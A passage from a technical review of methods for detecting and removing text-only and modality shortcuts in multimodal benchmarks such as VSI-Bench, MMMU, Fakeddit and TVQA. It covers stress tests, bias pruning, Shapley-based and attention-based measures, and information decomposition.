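| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | +4.1 |
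| MMMU (college subjects) | −0.7 |

Training raised scores the most on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench. Their designers generated the questions from templates, so the same wordings and objects recur, and a model can learn which answers go with them. The gain on MMStar was smaller but still notable, because its designers had already removed items that models not trained on the benchmark could answer without images.

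The first version of the paper, from 2025, used Qwen2.5-7B and reported much larger gains, including 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. The newer figures replace these, but the old ones show a weakness of the measure. Before this training, the model scored 25.0% on VSI-Bench, lower than the 34.0% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. When the starting score is this low, some of the gain may come from learning the answer format or the overall distribution of answers rather than from clues in individual questions.

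MMMU's result doesn't show that its questions require the images, since GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without them. The gain measures only what the training adds. Training on four fifths of MMMU's 900 validation questions adds little because those 720 questions are spread over many college subjects, and learning the answer to one about accounting hardly helps with one about anatomy. GPT-4o was using knowledge it had acquired before it received any MMMU questions.

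On VSI-Bench, by contrast, making the language model larger hardly improved its text-only score, because general text doesn't reveal how many chairs are in a particular room. But a model trained on the benchmark's other questions can learn that the number is usually two. Testing a model with and without this training therefore finds different faults, and a benchmark can pass either test and fail the other. The test without training needs a strong model, because a small one may lack knowledge that a larger one would use.

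A small gain from text-only training doesn't prove that a benchmark has no learnable patterns. A better model or more training data might reveal some, and others may not be detectable from the text alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* reports that a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI, and that adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The added noun was often something like "camera", which wouldn't help a person judge whether a boy is crying.

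The same approach can detect clues in images. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict whether a question was answerable from either the question alone or the image alone. In one part of the TUBench benchmark, where questions had been made unanswerable by masking part of the image, the image classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, since it only had to detect the masking. The text classifier was equally successful on one part of another benchmark, MM-UPD. To check their own 300 questions, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation and kept all questions about an image in the same fold, so that a classifier could not rely on what it had learned about that image in training.

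### What a random forest reveals

The tuned language model doesn't show which clues it uses, so Brown and colleagues also run the test with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Because a random forest can't take raw text as input, the researchers have to convert each question into a list of features, such as the objects it mentions and how often each object has been the correct answer in the training folds. This is practical when the questions come from templates, but hard for benchmarks such as MMMU, where people wrote the questions individually. A random forest needs no graphics processor and shows how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

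One example is the set of VSI-Bench questions that ask for an object's longest dimension in centimetres. The random forest used six features: the type of object and five statistics about that type, calculated from the training folds. The average size of that type of object, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 96.8% of the total feature importance, so the forest mostly predicted the usual size for each type.

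Guessing the average size works very well for objects that vary little. The dishwashers averaged 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, while the radiators averaged 146.3 cm, with a standard deviation of 110.4 cm. VSI-Bench also gives partial credit for numerical answers, equal to the share of ten error limits, from 5% to 50%, that the answer meets. A guess of 90 cm for an 87 cm dishwasher is within 5% and earns full credit, while a guess of 146 cm for a 250 cm radiator is 42% too low and earns 20%. The forest scored 61.4% on these questions, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer.

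Partial credit makes guessing easier on counting questions as well. *ReVSI* reports that the answer is "2" in 53% of them, but always answering "2" scores 62% because it also earns partial credit when the answer is 3.

These results suggest that designers could drop objects whose size hardly varies, or look for unusually large and small examples of each type. But the feature importances describe only the forest, and a vision-language model may answer the same questions in a different way.

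Hand-made features can also leak the answer. Some features designed for CV-Bench depended on the held-out question's own correct answer, such as how often that answer had been right for the same two objects. A forest using this feature would have information that no model has during a real test. The revised paper excludes such features from the scores it reports.

### Iterative Bias Pruning

Once every item has a score, researchers can remove the most predictable ones. Iterative Bias Pruning, the procedure that Brown and colleagues propose, resembles AFLite but uses scores based only on the text:

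1. Run the Test-set Stress-Test and calculate s(x) for every item.
2. Stop if no score is above a chosen threshold.
3. Remove a batch of items with the highest scores.
4. Run the test again on the remaining items, and continue until the total number removed reaches a set limit.

Removing items in smaller batches requires more training but catches clues that emerge as other items are removed. The researchers also have to decide which items to rank against each other for removal. In VSI-Bench, scores for multiple-choice and numerical questions are on different scales, so one version of the procedure ranks the two formats separately. Another version ranks each question type separately.

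Lowering the average s(x) does not guarantee a better benchmark. When Brown and colleagues ranked the two formats separately, the average s(x) of the remaining items fell steadily as they removed more of them. But after 1,000 removals, the vision-blind gap of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B was still 12.4 points, the same as before any removals. The items that a random forest can predict are not necessarily the ones a vision-language model answers without the video.

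### VSI-Bench-Debiased

VSI-Bench-Debiased is the cleaned version of VSI-Bench that other researchers now use. The first version of the paper said it was made with Iterative Bias Pruning, but the revised version describes it as an earlier pilot made with hand-written filters. *ReTAC* (2026), which uses the set to evaluate a system for answering spatial questions about videos, likewise describes the set's filtering as manual and specific to each kind of question. The filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 items, or 54%.

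On the remaining 2,362 items, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B scored 32.0% with text only, down from 44.7%. Its score with the video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

The next table compares that result with the results of other ways of removing items, using the same model. The random-removal figure is the average of ten attempts, shown with their standard deviation.

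| Method | Items removed | Vision-blind gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 ± 0.6 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, formats ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

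Comparison with random removal shows whether the choice of items mattered or only their number. The choice clearly mattered, because the hand-written filters widened the gap by far more than chance variation would explain. The algorithm achieved about half as much improvement as the filters when it removed the same number of items of each type.

The benefit was largely confined to two models. The gap widened most for Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial questions about videos, from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five models without such training, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points. This fits the idea that the filters removed learnable patterns, because removing a pattern does not hurt a model that never learned it.

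Some of the patterns evidently remained in the cleaned items. Without the video, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B still scored about 12 points higher on those items than the original model did.

The filters also changed the mix of tasks that the benchmark's overall score averages over. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 68.9% of the hard ones, but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Easy direction questions rose from 4% to 9% of the benchmark, while medium ones fell from 7% to 2%, leaving only 54. The new mix doesn't explain the wider gap, because when Brown and colleagues randomly removed items from each type at the same rates as the filters, the gap stayed at 12.4 points.

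Mistakes in the answer key are a separate problem. In VSI-Bench, *ReVSI* found doors and windows with physically impossible heights, caused by errors in the 3D scans behind the questions. A text-only model that expects a door of normal height will be confident in a different answer, so the item gets a low s(x). Filtering by s(x) would tend to keep such items, even though a model that measured the door correctly would be marked wrong.

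### Where pruning did not work

On MMMU, the method made no detectable difference. When Brown and colleagues removed the 100 items with the highest Δs(x) from the set of 900, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap grew from 6.7 to 7.5 points. This small improvement is well within the range that random removal produces. Across 1,000 random removals of 100 items, the gap averaged 6.69 points, with a standard deviation of 0.58, and sometimes reached 8.75. The lack of a detectable effect would be expected if MMMU has few learnable patterns, because the ranking by Δs(x) would then be mostly noise. Removing the items that models answer from knowledge would require a different score.

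The selection also depends heavily on the model that produces the scores. The language model and the random forest each produced a list of 200 VSI-Bench items to remove, and only about 19 items were on both lists. Part of this difference may come from the ranking measures, which were Δs(x) for the language model and s(x) for the forest. But when Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B using the same measure, only 59.7% of the 1,000 highest-ranked items remained. They conclude that no single set of items is the correct one to remove.

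### Reading scores on the cleaned set

Developers of spatial models often report results on VSI-Bench-Debiased to show that their improvements come from vision. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7% and 63.3% on VSI-Bench and 6.3 points lower on the debiased set, and interprets the limited drop as evidence of robust spatial understanding. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had no special spatial training, also fell by 6.3 points in Brown and colleagues' tests. The debiased set is harder for ordinary models too, so the size of the drop does not show how much a model relied on shortcuts.

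Comparing two models on both sets is more informative. *SpatialDuet* (2026) combines two existing models, and it scored 6.87 points higher than one of them, Cambrian-S-3B, on a test portion of VSI-Bench and 6.74 points higher on the cleaned items from that portion. *SIMS-V* (2025), which trained models on simulated scenes, reports gains of 7.7 and 5.4 points on the cleaned set. These results make it less likely that the improvements depended on the patterns that the filters removed. The improvements could still depend on the patterns that remain, which helped the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B reach 32.0% without the video. Running each improved model without the video on the same cleaned items would show how much of its gain remains.

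## Labelling each item as text-biased, image-biased or balanced

The score s(x) from the Test-set Stress-Test measures how predictable an item's answer is from the text. A low score doesn't distinguish items that need both inputs from items that can be answered from the image alone. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to label every item in a benchmark as text-biased, image-biased or balanced without human judges. Earlier automatic methods, such as information decomposition, had described only whole datasets.

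Lin and colleagues worked on two multimodal misinformation benchmarks: Fakeddit, with over 680,000 Reddit posts, and MMFakeBench, with 11,000 items, many of them generated by AI. Each item is a picture with a caption, and a model called a detector decides whether the pair contains misinformation. A caption announcing that Adolf Hitler has come back to life is false whatever the picture shows, so the item is text-biased. An item with a photograph of an impossibly fat cat is image-biased. Lin and colleagues calculated three measures for each item and combined the resulting labels by a vote.

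### Modality benefit

Modality benefit uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. Each member's share is the average change in payoff when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join.

Here the members are the text and the image. The payoff V is zero if the detector is wrong and equals the number of inputs it received if it is right. A correct text-only detector therefore earns 1, and a correct detector with both inputs earns 2. With two members there are only two possible orders, which gives:

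text benefit = ½ × [V(text) + V(both) − V(image)]

image benefit = ½ × [V(image) + V(both) − V(text)]

Each item is labelled as biased towards the input with the higher benefit, or as balanced if the benefits are equal. Suppose the text alone is enough to answer the item and the image alone is not, so V(text) is 1, V(image) is 0 and V(both) is 2. The text gets ½ × (0 + 1 + 2) = 1.5 and the image gets ½ × (0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the item is text-biased. If either input alone is enough, each gets ½ × (1 + 2 − 1) = 1, so the item is balanced. It is also balanced if both inputs are needed, because each gets ½ × (0 + 2 − 0) = 1.

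Redundant and synergistic items therefore receive the same scores and label. A subset of "balanced" items can still contain many that a model can answer from the text alone.

Subtracting one formula from the other leaves V(text) − V(image), so the detector that receives both inputs doesn't affect the label. An item is balanced whenever the two single-input detectors are both right or both wrong. The two values are also equal for items that all three detectors get wrong, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values can't classify these sensibly.

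The detectors' accuracy suggests that most of the ties on Fakeddit came from items that each detector could get right alone. On validation items, the text-only detector was right 89.2% of the time and the image-only detector 79.9%, so both were right on at least 69% of the items and both were wrong on at most 11%. Some correct answers were luck, since there are only two possible answers.

Better detectors can make the measure useless. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on MMFakeBench, and these scored 100% on validation items whether they were given the image, the text or both. In the later human check, every MMFakeBench item tied and so was labelled balanced.

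### Modality flow

Modality flow looks inside a single vision-language model, the fine-tuned MiniCPM-V 2.6. Attention weights determine how much information each token, whether a piece of text or of the encoded image, draws from the others. To estimate how much a connection matters, Lin and colleagues multiply its attention weight by a gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error would change if the weight changed slightly:

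S = | Σ (A_h × ∂L/∂A_h) |

A_h holds the attention weights of one attention head, L is the model's error on the item, and the sum covers all the heads. Lin and colleagues use only the last attention layer. They add up the scores of the connections from the image tokens to the output token, do the same for the text tokens, and convert the two totals to shares. If the shares differ by less than 0.25, as with 0.60 and 0.40, they label the item balanced.

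The labels depend heavily on whether scores are totalled or averaged per token. Of the items in the human check, 35% from Fakeddit and 29% from MMFakeBench were text-biased using totals, compared with 99% and 100% using averages. Averaging lowers the image's score because an image usually has many more tokens than a caption, and many of them show only background.

One of the researchers chose the threshold of 0.25 after labelling 20 separate items from the two datasets by hand. With a threshold of zero, the accuracy of the final vote on MMFakeBench would have been 63.0% instead of 83.3%.

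This measure also depends on the model. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on conflicting evidence from different modalities and found that all of them generally showed a clear preference for one. A text-heavy flow may therefore reflect the model's preference rather than the item.

### Modality causal effect

For the third measure, a vision-language model finds the main object in the picture and a language model picks out the key words in the caption. This divides each item into four parts: the main object, the rest of the picture, the key words and the other words.

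Lin and colleagues then assume a causal graph, a diagram of which things influence which. Each part can influence the answer directly, and the main object and key words can also influence it through their combination. For the key words, the two kinds of effect are:

direct effect = O(w, f\*) − O(w\*, f\*)

indirect effect = O(w, f) − O(w, f\*)

O is the output, w stands for the key words, and f stands for their combination with the main object. An asterisk means that a placeholder replaces the content. The direct effect is the change in output from restoring the key words while the combination remains a placeholder. The indirect effect is the further change from then restoring the combination.

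Each item has four direct effects, one for each of the two parts of the caption and the two parts of the picture, and two indirect effects. An item is text-biased if the largest of these six effects is a direct effect of part of the caption, image-biased if it is a direct effect of part of the picture, and balanced if it is an indirect effect.

Lin and colleagues use three separate detectors rather than tracing these paths inside one model. They run the text-only detector on the words, the image-only detector on the parts of the picture and the image-text detector on the combination. They then use the tanh function to scale the two single-input outputs to between −1 and 1, leave the combined output as it is, and add all three. This choice of scale may partly determine whether a direct or an indirect effect is larger.

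### The vote and the human check

The final label is the one that at least two of the three measures give. If all three differ, the item gets the label that is most common overall.

To check the labels, Lin and colleagues asked three graduate students to rate 300 items from each dataset. The students scored each item from 0 to 5 on how far the image alone allowed a prediction, how far the text alone did, and how far the two together allowed a prediction that neither allowed alone. The highest average score determined the human label. The students agreed closely with each other and judged about three quarters of the items balanced.

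The table gives the percentage of items on which each method matched the human label. Always answering "balanced" is the natural baseline because that label is so common.

| Method | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Always "balanced" | about 75 | about 74 |
| Modality benefit | 71.67 | 48.67 |
| Modality flow | 65.67 | 50.33 |
| Modality causal effect | 64.67 | 68.33 |
| Vote | 79.33 | 83.33 |

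Each measure used alone did worse than always answering "balanced". The vote did better, but on Fakeddit only by about 13 items out of 300. Accuracy understates the vote's usefulness, since always answering "balanced" would never find a biased item. The vote's text-biased labels matched the human labels 57% of the time on Fakeddit and 75% on MMFakeBench. Its image-biased labels matched 57% and 69% of the time.

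Lin and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by keeping only the items labelled balanced. Measured against the human labels, this would lower the share of biased items from 25% to 14.5% on Fakeddit and from 26% to 14.2% on MMFakeBench. It would remove about a fifth of each dataset, and people considered more than a third of the items removed from Fakeddit to be balanced.

Using one measure instead of the vote can work much better or much worse. Keeping only the items that modality flow labels as balanced would leave under 4% biased items on Fakeddit but 30% on MMFakeBench, a higher share than before the cleaning.

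The human labels also mean something different from the automatic ones. The students' third question describes synergy, and they had no category for redundant items. Someone who could judge an item from either input would give high scores to the image and the text separately, so the item would probably get one of the biased labels. The same item would count as balanced under modality benefit.

People also can't see the patterns that a trained detector uses. They judged that about 75% of the Fakeddit items needed both inputs, yet the text-only detector was right on 89% of validation items. If the judged items are similar to the validation items, the detector must have been right on most of the balanced ones, even if it got every biased item right. A text-only model can therefore succeed on items that people label as balanced.

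### Changing the detectors

The labels depend heavily on which detectors produce them. Lin and colleagues replaced one detector at a time and recalculated the vote's accuracy.

| Detector replaced | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.33 | 83.33 |
| Image-only | 68.33 | 71.67 |
| Image-text | 76.67 | 60.00 |
| Text-only | 74.67 | 63.00 |

In five of the six cases with a replacement, the vote was no better than always answering "balanced". Combining three detectors for each kind of input didn't restore the advantage, and the vote then scored 73.33% on Fakeddit.

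Changing the image-text detector on MMFakeBench lowered accuracy mainly through the causal measure, whose own accuracy fell from 68.33% to 44.00%. Modality benefit stayed at 48.67%, as expected, because the detector cancels out of its label. But on Fakeddit, the same change lowered modality benefit by three points, which the published formula can't explain.

Masking tests give some evidence that the biased labels are valid. When Lin and colleagues masked 60% of the text in items labelled text-biased, the original image-text detector's accuracy fell by 28.6 points on MMFakeBench and 9.3 on Fakeddit. Masking 60% of the image instead lowered it by 6.1 and 5.1 points. For items labelled image-biased, masking the image lowered accuracy more than masking the text did, but the drops from masking the image were only 3.6 and 5.2 points.

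### The modality importance score

Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, found a simple way to separate redundant from synergistic items. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions about videos three times: from the subtitles, from frames of the video, and from both. Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the modality importance scores are:

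video importance = result with both − result with subtitles only

subtitle importance = result with both − result with video only

Each score measures what one input adds to the other. In one example, a woman says "stitch me up" and the video shows her bleeding. Either input reveals that she is bleeding, so neither adds anything and both scores are 0. When the answer can be found only by combining the two inputs, both scores are 1.

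The next table compares this method with modality benefit for every possible pattern of results. Subtitles count as the text and video as the image, and the text score comes first in each pair.

| Text only | Image only | Both | Shapley values | Modality benefit label | Importance scores | Importance label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1.5, 0.5 | Text-biased | 1, 0 | Text-biased |
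| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.5, 1.5 | Image-biased | 0, 1 | Image-biased |
| Right | Right | Right | 1, 1 | Balanced | 0, 0 | Redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1, 1 | Balanced | 1, 1 | Synergistic |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0, 0 | Balanced | 0, 0 | Always wrong |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0, 0 | Balanced | −1, −1 | None |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5, −0.5 | Text-biased | 0, −1 | Text-biased |
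| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5, 0.5 | Image-biased | −1, 0 | Image-biased |

A negative importance score means adding the input turned a right answer into a wrong one. The scores alone can't distinguish redundant items from items the model always gets wrong, so Park and colleagues also check whether the answers were correct.

They applied the method to questions from TVQA, which uses television shows, LifeQA, which uses everyday YouTube videos, and AVQA, which asks about sounds and the objects making them. AVQA has no subtitles, so they used a written label for the sound, such as "civil defense siren". The table gives the percentage of questions of each kind.

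| Kind of question | TVQA | LifeQA | AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle-biased | 22.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Video-biased | 33.9 | 33.6 | 11.7 |
| Redundant | 35.1 | 36.3 | 78.5 |
| Synergistic | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Always wrong | 7.0 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

These figures show that a question can be labelled "balanced" without needing both modalities. Modality benefit would label 450 of the 1,019 TVQA questions balanced, but only 21 of those are synergistic by Park and colleagues' method. In AVQA, whose designers intended most questions to need both sight and sound, the corresponding figure is 5 out of 666.

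The method probably undercounts synergistic questions, because a lucky guess from either input alone is enough for a question to lose the label. One TVQA question asks about a patient who doesn't want to go to the hospital. The video leaves two plausible answers and the subtitles leave three. A model that guessed once from each input would get both wrong only a third of the time (1/2 × 2/3), so the method would usually miss this question even if the model always answered it correctly with both inputs together. Repeating each run several times would reduce the problem.

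Park and colleagues also asked four people to answer 197 of the TVQA questions. On the questions where everyone given the same input agreed, the human results matched GPT-4 Turbo's labels moderately well, and no question was synergistic. GPT-4 Turbo always got 11 of these questions wrong, but people could answer 8 of them from the video. The model had missed what the video showed, so these 8 questions were image-biased for people but not for the model.

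The labels carried over to other models. For four video models, replacing the subtitles with unrelated ones lowered average accuracy on subtitle-biased questions by 51.7 points, while replacing the video lowered it by only 1.7. On video-biased questions, replacing the video lowered average accuracy by 19.0 points, while replacing the subtitles lowered it by 1.0.

### Attention-based measures

Measures that compare answers need several runs for each item. Attention weights are available from a single run, and some researchers use them to measure text dominance, the tendency of a model to give text more attention than other inputs. In *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the main measure compares the average attention on a text token with the average on an image token:

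Modality Dominance Index = (A_T / n_T) / (A_I / n_I)

A_T and A_I are the total attention on text and image tokens, and n_T and n_I are the numbers of those tokens. A value above 1 means that the average text token receives more attention than the average image token. A companion measure, the Attention Efficiency Index, divides the text's share of attention by its share of tokens.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, the image tokens together received 54% of the attention, even though the Modality Dominance Index of 33.1 in the last two layers looks like extreme neglect of the images. Each item had about 3,584 image tokens and 119 text tokens, so each image token's share was tiny.

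Wu and colleagues showed the effect of token count by repeating an audio model's input. With ten copies of the audio tokens, the model's index rose from 1.16 to 8.70. If the model had kept dividing its total attention in the same way, the index would have risen tenfold. It rose about 7.5-fold, which suggests that the audio's total share of attention grew even though the index indicated greater text dominance.

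He, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing the Curse* that per-token attention measures are unreliable when image resolution changes. Doubling an image's width and height produces about four times as many tokens, so attention per token falls even if the image's total share stays the same. Their tests of Qwen2.5-VL used images from 112 to 896 pixels on each side, roughly a 64-fold difference in token count. A per-token index would therefore tend to label items with large images as text-biased.

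Their alternative, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance, compares attention within groups of inputs with similar numbers of tokens. It also gives more weight to the layers that contribute most to correct answers. He and colleagues report that this removes the false rise in text dominance at high resolutions.

The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' results, the index for the middle layers rose from 21 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 92 in the 72-billion-parameter version, while the index for the last layers fell from 33 to 24. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026), which examined attention to worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured text tokens in every layer, while Gemma-3-12B alternated between text-dominated and image-dominated layers.

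Token count may not fully explain low attention to images. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that image tokens also received lower total scores than text tokens before the softmax, the step that converts raw scores into attention weights. However, raw scores can be negative, so adding tokens can lower the total, and this comparison doesn't entirely remove the effect of token count. Spreading attention over more tokens can also make the model's answers worse. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) describes cases where a model's answer changed from right to wrong after transformations such as padding the image, and suggests that the extra tokens diluted attention to the relevant regions.

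Low attention to image tokens doesn't necessarily mean that a model neglects the image either. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) replaced image tokens with the text tokens closest to them in meaning, and attention to those positions rose substantially. The paper suggests that image tokens need less attention because the image encoder has already done much of the processing.

### Does attention identify the input that matters?

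Wu and colleagues found that removing the image did the most damage where text dominance was highest, the opposite of what we would expect if attention measured an item's bias. They sorted MMMU-Pro items into five groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's dominance index. Removing the images raised accuracy from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest index and lowered it from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest. A filter based on the index would therefore have removed the items that needed their images most. This is one model on one benchmark, and the groups may have been small, since the percentages are all multiples of five.

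In another experiment, Wu and colleagues discarded 90% of the image tokens, either at random or by keeping the most informative ones. Both methods lowered the index from 15.6 to about 3.5, even though their effects on accuracy differed. Accuracy was 33.2% with all the tokens, 30.3% after random removal and 33.7% after informed selection. Wu and colleagues caution that their indices describe how attention is distributed and don't measure how much each input causes the answer.

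Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, tested attention against the effects of removing an input in models that described videos with sound. For each of 543 words generated by Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, they recorded whether blacking out the video or silencing the audio reduced the model's score for the word more. Blacking out the video caused the larger reduction for 464 words, so always guessing "video" would be right 85% of the time.

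Three attention measures scored 85% to 86%, but only because they nearly always pointed to the video. They identified at most 11% of the words that depended more on the audio. With video-dependent and audio-dependent words weighted equally, they scored 50% to 55%, compared with 50% for always guessing the same input. Multiplying the input by its gradient scored 58%. A more elaborate method by Cascone and colleagues, which traces each word's score back through the model, scored 76%, but only 48% on another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5.

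These tests compared audio with video and didn't include the exact attention-times-gradient score that Lin and colleagues use, but the general concern still applies to that score. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) cites evidence that attention weights can be changed without affecting predictions and that gradient-based methods can be unstable and noisy.

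### Shapley values for individual tokens

Shapley values can also measure each token's contribution. They are estimated by masking many combinations of tokens and observing how the output changes. In *MM-SHAP* (2022), the text's contribution is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of its tokens, divided by the sum for all tokens. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends the method to models that generate text. The result doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Taking absolute values also discards direction, so an image that supports the answer suggested by the text counts the same as one that opposes it.

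Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, keep the direction. They first record the probabilities that a model assigns to each option from the text alone, p_text. The value of a set of tokens S is how much closer those tokens bring the model to that text-only answer:

v(S) = D(p_text ‖ p_none) − D(p_text ‖ p_S)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model's probabilities are p_S when it receives the tokens in S, and p_none when all the question and image tokens are masked. A token with a positive Shapley value pulls the model towards its text-only answer, and a negative value means it pulls away. The score for language prior bias, LPB, combines the average Shapley value of the text tokens, t, with that of the image tokens, i:

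LPB = t − [ln(1 + e^(−i)) − ln 2]

The part in brackets is zero when the image tokens, on average, move the model neither towards nor away from its text-only answer, and it grows as they move the model away from that answer. A high LPB therefore means that the text moved the model towards its text-only answer and the image did little to counteract this.

On VLind-Bench-LP, where images contradict common sense, answers with higher LPB were much more likely to be wrong. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues pooled the answers of nine models and sorted them into ten groups by LPB. Accuracy was 96% in the lowest group and 15% in the highest. The relationship was much weaker on more ordinary questions. A randomly chosen wrong answer by Qwen3-VL-8B had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 63% of the time on POPE and 64% on yes/no questions from VQA v2, compared with 50% by chance.

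Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues suggest that correct answers with a high LPB could identify benchmark items answerable without the image, but they didn't test this use. LPB has one advantage over modality benefit here. A photograph of a ripe banana supports the text-only answer "yellow", so it doesn't shift the model away from that answer, and LPB can remain high even though modality benefit would classify the item as balanced.

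LPB's scale depends on each model's text-only probabilities, so averages aren't directly comparable between models. Calculating LPB by sampling took 1,500 runs and 23 seconds per item, though a small network trained to predict the Shapley values reduced this to 0.13 seconds. Since the calculation already requires the model's text-only answer, a benchmark designer with an answer key can check whether that answer is right instead.

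## Estimating what evidence each item needs from many models' answers

The modality importance scores can distinguish redundant items from synergistic ones, but Park and colleagues calculated them from one model's answers. Two older fields offer other ways to make this distinction. Information theory can divide the evidence for an answer between the image and the text. Item response theory, from educational testing, estimates each question's properties from many test-takers' answers.

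### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition splits what the image and the text reveal about the answer into four parts. Redundant information is available from either input, unique image information only from the image, unique text information only from the text, and synergistic information only from the two together. Each part is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely.

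Suppose a small benchmark shows a red or blue card and asks about one of the two colours, with all four combinations equally common.

| Card in the image | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Is the card red? | Yes |
| Red | Is the card blue? | No |
| Blue | Is the card red? | No |
| Blue | Is the card blue? | Yes |

The answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" given only the card or only the question, but the two together determine it. All of the information, one bit, is therefore synergistic. The answer is "no" exactly when the two colours differ, a pattern called XOR.

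Most cases are harder, because there are only three equations for the four unknown parts, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out:

information from the image = redundant + unique image

information from the text = redundant + unique text

information from both = redundant + unique image + unique text + synergistic

Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone provides 0.31 bits about the answer, and the two together provide 0.81. The equations require synergy to be 0.19 bits larger than redundancy, but they don't determine either value. Synergy could be 0.50 bits with redundancy at 0.31, or 0.19 bits with redundancy at zero. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy to choose between such solutions. The review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes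 several competing definitions.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use a definition that gives 0.50 and 0.31 in the coin example. They consider every way of re-pairing the two inputs that preserves how each input alone relates to the answer, and find the pairing in which the two together give the least information about the answer. The synergistic part is the information the two inputs together give in the real data, minus that minimum.

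This method classed 75% of the information in VQA v2 as synergistic, and 83% in CLEVR, the set of computer-generated scenes. The 75% is a share of information, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the items are synergistic. The method also can't label individual items, because it searches for the minimum over the whole dataset at once and produces only one set of four numbers.

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted a contribution for each item from BATCH, the approximate version of Liang and colleagues' method. An item's contribution depends on which other items are in the same random batch, so they averaged each contribution over 50 batches. They describe the results as diagnostics, not as true item-level quantities.

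The decomposition can also describe models. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied it to the predictions of 26 models without using the correct answers. On MMBench, the models used much synergistic information and little that was unique to the image, whereas Madaan and colleagues had found a strong image bias on that benchmark. One likely reason is that Xiu and colleagues replaced all the text with noise in their image-only condition, which probably hid the answer options too, while Madaan and colleagues kept the options.

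### Scoring single items with LSMI

*Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) introduces LSMI, which estimates the four parts for each item. For a single item, the information from an input is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the probability of the correct answer. If the text raises that probability from 25% to 75%, it provides ln 3, or about 1.1 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). If the text lowers the probability, the value is negative.

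LSMI fills the gap left by the three equations with a formula for redundancy:

redundancy = min[h(image), h(text)] − min[h(image | answer), h(text | answer)]

Here h is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an input's probability, so unusual inputs have high values. The second pair of surprisals is calculated given the correct answer. The formula gives the redundancy, and the three equations then determine the other parts.

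On XOR data with a little noise, LSMI estimated 0.691 nats of synergy, close to the true value of 0.693. On Food-101, a dataset of images and texts about 101 kinds of food, LSMI took 8 minutes, while BATCH took more than 16 hours.

For one Food-101 item whose image and text both describe a sandwich, LSMI estimated 4.6 nats of redundant information, the maximum for 101 equally common classes, and zero for the other parts. For another item, where only the text was informative, it estimated 6.1 nats of unique text information, −1.5 nats of redundant information and zero for the other parts.

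The negative redundancy is a side effect of the formula. If the image has the lower surprisal both before and after the answer is known, the formula counts all of the image's information as redundant, including misleading information, and the image's unique information is always zero. Under the same condition, an item answerable only from the image would get 4.6 nats of redundancy, −4.6 of unique text information and 4.6 of synergy. LSMI could therefore mislabel image-dominant items.

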